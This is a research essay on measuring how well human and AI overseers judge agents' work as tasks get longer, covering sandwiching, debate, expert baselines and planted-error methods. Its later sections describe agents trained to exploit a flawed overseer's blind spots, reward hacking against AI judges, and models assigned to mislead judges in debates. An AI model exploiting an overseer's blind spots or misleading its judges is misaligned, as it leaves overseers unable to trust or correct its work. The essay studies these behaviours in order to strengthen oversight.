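The counts leave out most of the items that the annotators found unreliable. Recchia and colleagues dropped 97 of the original 319 medical questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. In CELS, the researchers scored only sentences on which the specialists agreed.

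Each model had to decide whether a solution was correct and describe any error it found. A Claude model then compared that description with the expert's. These are the results on GPQA Diamond Plus:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Flawed solutions whose error it named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 76% | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 92% | 42% | 65% |
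| GPT-4o | 70% | 75% | 34% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 96% | 62% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 68% | 46% | 31% |

GPT-4o scored five points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet in balanced accuracy but 24 points below it in naming errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged nearly every flawed solution, but it flagged at least 42% of them without naming the error the expert had marked. It also flagged most of the sound solutions, so its high catch rate came in large part from a tendency to flag solutions whether or not they were flawed.

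Part of the gap between flagging and naming comes from the scoring. When o3-mini was given the sound and flawed solutions side by side, with labels saying which was which, its answer matched the experts' on the first error only 74% of the time. By that standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65% is quite good. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the Claude model that compared the descriptions may favour certain styles of explanation.

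The hardest test used arguments that reach the right verdict about a Python program through faulty reasoning. Human programmers found the flaw in 26% of them. In a later version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, and the best one found the flaw in 40%.

Models beat the human experts on several of these tasks. On the medical answers, a single clinician caught 44% of the flawed ones and flagged 8% of the sound ones, while o3-mini caught 78% and flagged none of the 62 sound ones. In the later version, the best model named 80% of the errors and the clinician named 34%. A panel of clinicians might have done better, since the ground truth combined several opinions. Lojban was the main exception in 2025, when every model did much worse than the human expert. In the later version, OpenAI's o3 matched the expert at naming errors, with 87% each.

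FindTheFlaws doesn't include how long each task would take a person, so it can't show by itself how accuracy changes with task length. But its scoring method would still work for longer tasks, and its results are a good reason to measure the expert's accuracy rather than assume it is higher than the model's.

### Four comparisons

To interpret an oversight scheme's accuracy, an experimenter needs to compare it with four baselines on the same items: the overseer without help, the AI system alone, an expert and a trivial rule.

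The unaided overseer should have the same review budget as the assisted one. Some studies instead use a baseline called consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A scheme could therefore beat consultancy merely by reducing accuracy less.

Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a series of conditions. The judge sees only the answer, then the answer with a one-sided defence, then the answer with one critique, and finally a full debate. For one pair of Qwen models, debate beat the one-sided defence by 14 points of macro-F1. With a simpler prompt, the lead shrank to 7 points because the score for the one-sided defence rose while the score for debate barely changed. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

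The AI-alone comparison scores the assistant's verdicts with no human involved. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that well-designed assistance should let the human-AI team outperform either member. It warns that a persuasive explanation can lead people to defer to the assistant every time, in which case the team is only as accurate as the assistant. If overseers score 70% alone and 80% with help, but the assistant scores 88% alone, the help makes the overseers more accurate, but they are making the assistant's verdicts worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* concludes that if AI alone consistently beats the team, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions. A developer might still want a person to check the assistant, because its accuracy on test items doesn't establish that it is trustworthy elsewhere.

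The accuracy of experts who have ample time is an estimate of how accurate verdicts on the work can be. If experts judge only 75% of tasks correctly at some task length, an overseer who judges 72% correctly is close to the best achievable accuracy.

A trivial rule shows how much an overseer could achieve without examining the work. Shah and colleagues gave judges a record of which standards had been replaced, with half the entries missing. Looking up standards in that record catches 24 of the 48 faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 25 with the record, but 43 from the documents alone. Without the lookup for comparison, a reader might not realise that the judge was adding almost nothing to the record.

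Studies that vary task length need to test the rule of approving all short work and rejecting all long work. With 100 attempts at each length and the failure rates from the first example, this rule has a balanced accuracy of 81% over the whole set. Within either length, its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Experimenters should therefore calculate a separate score for each length band.

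Other shortcuts are harder to predict. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level so that difficulty alone couldn't reveal the answer. Their AI agents still worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them, and some groups contained more correct programs than others. An oversight study should check how well a rule would do if it used only the identity of the agent being overseen.

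### How much of the gap the help closes

Researchers often combine three of these accuracies into one number, the gap recovered:

G = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided).

If overseers score 60% unaided and 75% with help, and experts score 90%, then G = 15/30 = 0.5, so the help closes half the gap between unaided overseers and experts. A G of 0 means the help made no difference, and a G of 1 means the assisted overseers matched the experts. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) credits the measure to Burns and colleagues, who used it for strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels.

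When the expert is barely better than the unaided overseer, small errors in the scores can change G a lot. Suppose the unaided overseer scores 88%, the assisted overseer 89% and the expert 90%. G is again 0.5, but if chance raises the assisted score by three points, G becomes 2, and if chance lowers it by three points, G becomes −1. In the first case, where the gap was 30 points, the same errors would change G by only 0.1.

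Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used the formula with AUC to test methods for reading a model's knowledge from its internal activity. On one dataset, the lower and upper reference scores were so close (both rounded to 0.64) that the gap recovered (G) ranged from 5.38 to −23.80 depending on the method. They advise averaging the underlying scores before taking the ratio. If four domains have a G of 0.5 and a fifth has −20, the average of the ratios is −3.6, which describes none of the domains.

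Wen and colleagues chose two models with a substantial gap between them. Two researchers spent seven days tuning methods by hand, and their best one recovered 0.23 of the gap. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. Another of the agents' methods had recovered 0.78, but when the team tried it on a production model, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. A high G may therefore apply only to the models and data that produced it.

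G can also rise with task length while oversight gets worse. Suppose that on two-hour tasks the unaided overseer scores 80%, the assisted one 85% and the expert 95%, and that on 16-hour tasks they score 55%, 65% and 70%. Assisted accuracy falls by 20 points, but G doubles from 0.33 to 0.67 because the expert's accuracy falls too. If the expert does worse than the unaided overseer, the denominator is negative and G loses its usual meaning. Studies should therefore report all three accuracies for every length band, and G only where the gap between the expert and the unaided overseer is large compared with its sampling error.

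## Using expert answers to test weaker overseers

Much of the work that agents do on long tasks, such as a market analysis or a plan for merging two companies' records, cannot be scored by a program, so the experimenter has to get the correct verdict from people who are better judges than the overseer she is testing. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed finding a task at which an AI system outperforms one group of people but not another. The weaker group then tries to match the stronger group's judgements without that group's help.

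In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a coding model with their feedback. People who can't program then look for another process that works as well as the engineers' feedback. They might ask the model to explain technical terms, divide the problem among themselves, or have two models argue. In the customer-database example, office staff who can't read code would try to reach the same verdicts as database engineers.

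Cotra also said researchers should show that the human effort wouldn't have to grow much if each task took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate. Running the sandwiching experiment on several ranges of task length would test this directly.

### The 2022 experiment

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic turned the proposal into a protocol involving a model, non-experts, and experts. The non-experts may question the model however they like, but they may not use anything from the experts, including material the experts wrote earlier. The experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they judge how well the non-experts did. The non-experts therefore have to decide for themselves when to trust the model's answer, which mimics a future in which nobody can check it.

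Their own experiment was a simpler version. Ten people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model. Five worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and five on QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. To make the stories too long to check, this early experiment gave participants five minutes with a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

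| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four non-experts with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 93.5% |

The model closed 55% of the gap between non-experts and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY, but no experts took part. The 90% expert score on MMLU is another research team's guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the 93.5% on QuALITY comes from ordinary readers without a time limit. An "expert" on QuALITY is therefore just someone who has read the whole story, which is a useful definition for long tasks.

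Two other design choices make the results hard to generalize. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant from each group of five because these two people scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to count as non-experts for the study's purposes. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not get. This feedback probably mattered little, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

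### Deferring to the model

The gains may not mean that people caught the model's mistakes. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives her 55% alone. If the model is right 60% of the time and she defers to it whenever she doesn't know the answer, she scores 76% without evaluating any of its answers. These scores are close to the MMLU results.

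*Confirmation bias* reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that, on MMLU, assisted participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This fits the explanation above, although harder questions may also have prompted longer conversations. The paper also reports a 2025 experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. Its 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of the four questions.

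Participants scored about 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, though an exploratory analysis found that it helped in the cases where the model was wrong.

More research time didn't solve the problem in a second study. Its 106 freelancers saw the model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up, but the suggestions made no significant difference. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

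Reviewers' prior beliefs could easily distort an accuracy curve. If they assume that agents are reliable on short tasks and unreliable on long ones, they will shift from approving to rejecting as tasks get longer, whatever the quality of the work. This is another reason to tell them the true share of sound work in each length band. The experimenter should also ask reviewers how likely the work is to be sound, both before they open it and after they review it. The change between the two estimates is better evidence of what the review added than the final verdict alone.

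### Repeating the design in each length band

The first step is to find non-experts who fail without help. The experimenter should screen candidates on practice items from the same length band, using a cut-off fixed in advance. Dropping people after seeing their results, as Anthropic did, removes some of the people most likely to show that the help is useless. It also makes the rest look weaker than they are, since some of them scored badly by chance. The same people should review tasks in every band, because otherwise accuracy might fall only because the reviewers hired for the long tasks were worse. If they can do the shortest tasks unaided, that band can't test the help, but its results should still be included in the accuracy curve.

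Next, the experts write their reference before they see the agent's work. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working with an AI system did worse if they saw its answer before attempting the problem themselves, and the same probably applies to experts. For the database migration, the reference might list the kinds of record that the new database must contain, including those without a postcode, the checks to run, and the faults that would justify rejection. The agent may have found a sound approach that the expert never considered, so she needs to be able to amend the reference later. She should record each amendment and the reason for it, and a second expert should approve it.

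At least two experts should judge each item separately. If each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, and at that rate a single expert would be right about 82% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the graders were comparing pieces of work rather than passing or failing them. A flawless overseer would appear 82% accurate when scored against one such expert, and 92% accurate when scored against the majority of three. These figures are limits on the accuracy that the study can measure, and the experimenter should report one for every length band.

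Errors in the experts' answers can change the conclusion. Suppose an overseer's measured accuracy falls from 85% on two-hour tasks to 75% on twenty-hour tasks, while the experts' accuracy falls from 95% to 82%. If the overseer's mistakes are independent of the experts', the earlier formula for label errors, with the experts' error rate as e, gives a true accuracy of 89% at both task lengths, so the whole measured decline comes from the experts' errors.

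Experts' mistakes are rarely independent, though. Two engineers may both skip the same dull configuration file and wrongly agree that the program is sound. Their agreement then makes them seem more accurate than they are. This is probably more common on long tasks, where everyone has to skip something.

It helps to let the experts discuss their disagreements after they record separate verdicts. Sometimes one of them says she missed a fault, which settles the dispute. If they still disagree after seeing the same evidence, the instructions may be ambiguous, or the experts may want different things from the work. Such an item has no single correct verdict, so the overseer shouldn't lose marks on it. The experimenter should report how many such items there were and show the accuracy curve with and without them. If they are more common among long tasks, excluding them keeps only the clearest long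 tasks and makes the curve look flatter.

### What the experts cost

Expert hours grow at least in proportion to task length. In this estimate, two experts each do the task themselves as a reference, which takes the full task length T, and then review one attempt. If the review takes 27% of T, the average ratio in GDPval, the two experts spend a total of 2.54T per item. A third expert repeats the process whenever the first two disagree. The table assumes 30 items per band, $100 an hour, and guessed disagreement rates that rise with task length.

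| Task length | Items in dispute | Expert hours per item | Hours for 30 items | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 2.7 | 80 | $8,000 |
| 8 hours | 20% | 22 | 670 | $67,000 |
| 40 hours | 30% | 117 | 3,500 | $350,000 |

Tasks that are 40 times as long cost about 44 times as much, because longer tasks lead to more disputes. Freelancers in the second study in *Confirmation bias* earned $17.50 per question, or about $89,000 for some 5,000 answers before bonuses. The same amount would pay for the expert reference on fewer than eight forty-hour items.

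Judging several attempts against each reference saves expert time. With six attempts per task, each expert spends 0.44T per attempt instead of 1.27T, though six attempts at one task provide less evidence than attempts at six different tasks. An expert could also write only the requirements and checks, without doing the whole task, but she would probably miss problems that only come up during the work.

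Another way to save effort is to give the reference group more information instead of requiring more skill, as QuALITY did with reading time. *Automation collapse* mentions "parameterised sandwiching experiments", in which people with extra context check a set of answers, and researchers then test whether models can reach the same results using feedback from people without that context. In a length study, the people who built a forty-hour project could supply the reference with little extra effort, because they already know how its parts depend on each other. The overseers would be equally skilled engineers who had never seen the project, and the experimenter could vary how much of its history they receive. The builders shouldn't judge attempts they worked on. The resulting curve would measure the effect of missing context, so it may not apply to overseers who lack the skill.

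### Assistants that argue for the wrong answer

A helpful, honest assistant is an easy test of an oversight scheme. To test whether the scheme still works when the assistant is misleading, researchers assign a model to defend the wrong answer, either in consultancy or in a debate. This works only if the model can argue persuasively for the wrong answer.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots that failed for this reason. Five people with no programming experience saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. They could search the web and question AI advisers. The researchers hoped the gap between a layperson and a programmer would resemble the gap between an expert and a superhuman system.

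| Pilot | Questions | AI advisers | Correct with debate | Correct with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HumanEval (easier) | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | APPS (harder) | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With ten judgements in each cell, the differences between debate and a single adviser mean little. The judges' accuracy with a single adviser matters more. That adviser was assigned the wrong answer about half the time, so a persuasive one should often have misled non-programmers. But GPT-4 Turbo gave itself away by defending a wrong output as the result of a "metaphorical" reading of the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at deception, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. It argued for the wrong answer more readily on harder questions, but the adviser with the correct answer also made more mistakes on those. At least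 one judge worked through the function by hand, so the task was not reliably beyond the non-experts.

The team abandoned the setup and didn't count the result against debate. Its reasoning suggests an easy check for any study of this kind, which is to run the wrong adviser alone first in every length band. If non-experts nearly always see through it, researchers will learn little about misleading assistants from the main experiment. The check is especially important for long tasks, because a model has to keep a false account consistent across many files and may give itself away more often. The curve would then make long work look easier to oversee. The NYU team thought the best remedy was to train models specifically to mislead.

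### Models in place of people

Experiments with people take weeks, but a weaker model can play the non-expert in a few hours. A stronger model or a stored answer can play the expert. However, an ordinary chat model playing the expert has no incentive to mislead the weaker one. If it is simply more able, the weaker model does best by accepting all its answers, so the experiment tests deference rather than oversight. Debate partly avoids this problem by giving one side an incentive to mislead.

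Weak models also respond to help differently from people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and weaker models on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one. To keep them from drifting towards the same position, as the NYU advisers had, each had to argue in line with an assigned view of the whole topic.

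Human judges answered 41% of questions correctly before the debate and 58% after it. Judges with a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The benefit of debate is less certain than these gains suggest, because the debate group started ten points lower than the single-adviser group and finished only nine points higher. Combining several judges' verdicts after the debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the question with each other gave no further improvement.

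Results for the model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they were not really non-experts. When Carro and colleagues instructed half of them to start from a false belief, average accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%, as it was for people. Even then, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's. Two experimenters who piloted the same scheme on different models could therefore have reached opposite conclusions. Model judges are useful for finding faults in the procedure, but the accuracy curve for human overseers has to be measured with human judges.

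The evidence is more directly relevant when the overseer will be a model. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped three of five weak judges on code and logic problems with known answers. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarizing them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up with maths problems, found that debate did better than a one-sided defence in five of eight cases.

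One of those gains appeared only because the baseline was weak. In that maths case, debate scored 0.75 on macro-F1 and the one-sided defence scored 0.68, but a judge who saw only the answer also scored 0.75. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes another useful baseline, in which two AI advisers write their arguments independently and the judge reads both. Comparing debate with this baseline separates the value of the advisers' exchange from the value of a second opinion.

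The judges also relied heavily on the critic. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the difference, but much of the benefit still seems to come from adopting the critic's verdict. If critics make more mistakes on longer tasks, judges that rely on them this much will too.

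### Training an agent to exploit the overseer

All the experiments so far measure oversight of work that nobody has optimized to get past the overseer. Training does exactly that kind of optimization. To measure the effect, an experimenter can train an agent on a flawed overseer's scores and use a better overseer to see what the agent has learned. She can also make the test harsher by paying the agent for the difference between them:

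R = R_flawed + α(R_flawed − R_better).

Suppose the flawed overseer gives a piece of work a 4 and the better overseer gives it a 2. With α at 0.5, the agent earns 5. It would earn only 4 for work that both overseers score as a 4, so it gains by looking for errors that the flawed overseer misses. An oversight scheme that still produces good work under this incentive is probably robust.

Researchers tried this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames, in which the agent gives a clue that should lead a guesser to the good words and away from the bad ones. The flawed overseer overlooked some of the bad words. With the incentive α at 0.375, the number of good words the guesser found fell by about 0.65, but the flawed overseer's score fell by only 0.05, so she would hardly have noticed the decline. When the agent also had to name the words it was aiming at, which gave the overseer less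 to search, a drop of about 0.3 required twice the incentive and a more careless overseer.

The overseers in that game were short programs with flaws that the researchers chose, so the sizes of these effects don't transfer to people who review code. Some evidence comes from more realistic training. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models with rewards from an AI judge, found less reward hacking with debate than with the standard method. They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker judge while their accuracy at maths improved.

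Training an agent separately in each length band would take a lot of compute. Collecting, say, 20 attempts at each task and keeping the one with the highest R approximates this with less compute. If the overseer's accuracy falls faster with task length on these selected attempts than on ordinary ones, her blind spots are growing, and the ordinary curve overstates how accurate she would be during training.

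### When the model is better than the expert

The design stops working when the expert is no longer reliably better than the model. In some of the FindTheFlaws datasets, models already find more errors than a single specialist does. To detect this, the experimenter can send disputes between the agent and the expert to a panel that doesn't know which position is the agent's. If the panel usually sides with the agent, the experimenter can no longer use the expert's verdicts as ground truth in that length band. This may happen at different lengths in different fields, so the verdicts might become unusable only in a study's short bands or only in its long ones.

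Cotra expected that methods that let non-experts match experts would probably keep working once models became slightly better than the best people. Whether they do depends on why the methods worked. In *Confirmation bias*, many of the people who rejected a wrong answer had caught the model contradicting itself, which a more capable model may not do.

Her other suggestion was to give AI assistance to both groups. If assisted laypeople and assisted experts reach the same verdicts, the scheme may no longer depend on the overseer's own expertise. But they could also agree because both groups accepted the same mistake from the same assistant, so they should at least use different assistants. In fields such as share trading, the experimenter can check the verdicts by waiting to see what happens, and in mathematics she can sometimes use a computer-checked proof.

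*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) deals with the case where no trusted answer exists. Models write questions, answer them and criticize one another's answers, and a statistical model turns the results into a ranking. The ranking can show that one model is stronger than another, but it doesn't give the share of verdicts that are correct, which is needed for an accuracy curve. An experimenter can measure that share without an expert by planting the errors herself.

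## Planting errors and counting how many are caught

An experimenter takes work she believes is sound, plants one error in it and asks the overseer for a verdict. This can establish ground truth with little effort, even for work that took weeks. OpenAI used this method in 2024 to train and test a model that criticizes code, with contractors inserting bugs into code from ChatGPT. For the customer database, the experimenter could take a migration that keeps every record and add the line that drops customers without a postcode.

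### Choosing the work and the errors

The work must be sound before errors are planted in it, and the usual tests may be too weak to establish that. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested AI judges on recorded runs in which an agent looks up health records and places medical orders. Ghafouri used a run as a starting point only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of rules. The stricter rules were needed because the grader still accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check.

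Experts' work can also contain errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Objections to these discrepancies would have counted as false alarms, so Fox and colleagues corrected the notes before planting errors.

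The experimenter then lists the types of error that could occur, so that she doesn't plant only the ones that come easily to mind. Ghafouri used eight, from ordering a drug for the wrong patient to reporting an order that the agent never placed. The list should include faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, which AI judges often overlook. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) planted 60 misstated rules in engineering solutions with correct answers. None of the four AI judges they tried labelled more than about a third of the 60 as errors.

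The list of errors to plant should also include omissions. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. Eight designs of AI judge rated the faulty copy below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors of each kind.

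Omissions are hard to plant because long documents repeat facts. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 passed the checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. A database migration has the same problem if a later script repeats the deleted step. Longer work probably contains more repetition, so the experimenter should check that omissions make up the same share of planted errors in every length band.

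### Inserting and confirming the error

It helps to plan an error before inserting it. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had a language model first plan a flaw in a machine-learning experiment and then make the smallest edit that introduced it. The proposals were about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text.

The rest of the work then has to agree with the change. If Ghafouri altered a dose, the agent's final answer had to state the new dose too. A forty-table migration might mention the same rule in the code, the tests, the summary and the agent's transcript. Every mention the experimenter forgets to update is a clue for the overseer, and longer work has more mentions to update. The planted errors could then become easier to spot as tasks get longer, for reasons unrelated to the agent's real mistakes.

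Other clues include a change in writing style or a file dated later than its neighbours. Ebadian and colleagues used automated checkers to reject pairs with unnatural prose or other signs of tampering. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as rearranging the fields of an order. If an overseer flags harmless edits more often than untouched work, she is probably reacting to the editing itself.

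A set of errors can be unrealistic even if each one looks genuine. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 faulty programs from a language model for students' work. But 46% of the model's bugs were faults in a condition and another 22% were faults at a boundary, while the students' mistakes were more varied. An experimenter who uses a model to write errors should therefore set a quota for each type.

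People who know the subject then check that each error is real and matters. They should first judge the work without knowing what changed, then see the planted error and rule on it. If they think the change is a reasonable alternative, the experimenter should drop the item.

### Clean controls and credit

The original version, without a planted error, serves as the control. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers accepted all six sound files about computer networks, but they also accepted all 24 files with a planted defect. In Ghafouri's study, by contrast, judges who saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the sound runs, and they flagged faulty runs with the same final answer about equally often.

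Ghafouri's main score uses the pairs directly:

Δ = (pairs with only the faulty copy flagged − pairs with only the sound copy flagged) / all pairs.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 pairs and flags both copies in 30, only the faulty copy in 45 and only the sound copy in 5. Her catch rate is 75% and her false-alarm rate is 35%, so Δ, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.40. Ghafouri's judges, who could see the agent's actions and the database's responses, reached a Δ of about 0.8 on errors that left the final answer unchanged, with false alarms on 7% of sound runs.

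No overseer should judge both the faulty and the correct copy of an item, because comparing them would reveal the planted error. Two overseers can each judge the faulty copies of one half of the items and the correct copies of the other half.

An overseer earns credit only if she both rejects the work and names the planted error. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches. In 163 reviews, the reviewer named a specific functional concern but passed the patch anyway. In another 106, it passed the patch without raising any concern. Better search might help with those 106 reviews, but the other 163 require a clearer rule about what justifies rejection.

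### How many errors to plant in longer work

As tasks get longer, the experimenter can plant either one error per item or a constant number per page or per hour of work. This choice can determine the shape of the curve. The table is based on a hypothetical reviewer who has time to check one hour's worth of the agent's work, picks that portion at random and finds every error in it.

| Task length | One error per item: items flagged | One error per hour of work: items flagged | One error per hour of work: errors found |
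|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| 32 hours | 3% | 100% | 3% |

The reviewer's ability and review budget are the same throughout. With one planted error per item, she appears to become almost useless on long tasks. With one error per hour of task length, she rejects every faulty item but would still leave 31 of the 32 errors in a 32-hour program.

*Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment close to the first case. An AI reviewer checked drafts with at most one wrong financial figure and could look up a limited number of figures in the company's accounts. It caught about a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. Its catch rate depended mainly on how much of the draft it could check.

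Planting many errors causes a different problem if the overseer has to report how many there are. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that AI judges mostly overestimated the number of errors when human experts had marked fewer than six, and underestimated it when experts had marked more. The judges also undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one. Judges with this bias would seem to get worse on longer work simply because it contains more errors.

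Planting one error per item is the better default for the main accuracy curve. It tests whether the overseer can find a single serious fault and makes clear which one she needs to name. The experimenter can add a second set whose error density matches the agent's real failures, and score it by the share of errors found. Errors in the same item are not independent evidence. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), an apparent gain in planted-defect detection disappeared once the analysis accounted for this.

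In both designs, the errors should be spread evenly through the work. If most of them are near the beginning, an overseer who reads only the first few pages will seem more accurate than she is.

### What studies in 2026 found

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers, ten in each. AI models caught nearly all of the first batch, so Litvak made subtler errors, many of them deletions. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the final 100, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30.

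Between them, the systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the pooled figure is hard to interpret. The 11 systems in the paper's main table made about 3,600 comments, or roughly 360 per paper. An editor would have had to read them all to benefit from the 93 catches, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. Litvak also only spot-checked the planted errors, so a few may not have been errors.

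Tampered ML checks its planted errors much more carefully. It contains 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals, each pairing a faithful description of a published machine-learning experiment with a version that has one flaw. A model earns credit for a pair only if it picks the original in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

Ebadian and colleagues had 210 items reviewed by people with graduate training in machine learning, who judged 166 valid. The sample included extra items that the strongest models had failed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%. For most of the rejected items, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it clearly made the experiment worse.

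The invalid items were concentrated among the apparent misses. Reviewers accepted 38 of the 41 items that all three of the strongest models had solved, but only 52 of the 79 that all three had failed. Many apparent misses were therefore reasonable judgements, because the supposed flaws weren't clearly flaws. Ebadian and colleagues had also removed items that a panel of models found easy, which probably raised the share of invalid ones. Experimenters who make their errors harder to find should expect to spend more on checking that those errors are valid.

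Comparing two versions also makes the task easier for the models. Their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points when they scored each proposal separately, as an overseer with only one version would have to. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When models chose the flawed version, they had often noticed the relevant issue but excused it as standard practice.

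In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) planted 65 defects in analysis code and also made 69 defect-free changes as controls, which Litvak's study lacked. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and an AI code reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47. In 44 of those 46 cases, the reviewer named the planted defect in its stated reasons.

The reviewer caught 64 of the 65 planted defects but also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, so the whole process had a balanced accuracy of only about 70%. Some of these rejections were reasonable, since most of the objections named real weaknesses in the tests or code. The controls had no planted defects, but they could have other flaws that a strict reviewer might mention. When Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer, they caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and rejected 0 to 40 of the controls.

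Zhou based 11 of the planted errors on objections that the pipeline's reviewer had raised during earlier work. This makes these errors realistic, but it also favours the reviewer, because they are modelled only on errors it caught before, not on ones it missed.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Software engineers have used planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many natural errors a program still contains. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 US Air Force report, credits the idea to Harlan Mills, who described it at IBM in 1972. The method resembles one for counting fish, in which biologists release marked fish into a lake and see what share of a later catch is marked.

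Suppose an engineer plants 50 errors in a program, and a reviewer finds 40 of them along with 12 natural errors. She has found 80% of the planted errors. If she finds natural errors at the same rate, the program originally had

12 / 0.8 = 15

natural errors, so 3 remain. But if she finds natural errors at only half the planted rate, or 40%, the program had 12 / 0.4 = 30, and 18 remain. Her results are identical in both cases, so they can't show which estimate is right. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, states the assumption openly: the planted faults have to be representative of the actual ones.

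A second method doesn't require any planting. Two reviewers search the same work separately. If they find a and b errors, with c errors in common, the estimated total is

N = a × b / c.

In the 1977 report's example, a program has 100 errors. One reviewer finds 20 and the other finds 25. If both reviewers found 5 of the same errors, the estimated total is exactly 100. With 6 in common it would be 83, and with 4 it would be 125, so the estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small.

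The method also assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If 60 of the 100 errors are easy and neither reviewer can find the other 40, each might find 30 of the easy ones, with 15 in common. The estimate would be 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, which leaves out all the hard errors. If the reviewers search in very different ways, they find too few of the same errors and the estimate comes out too high.

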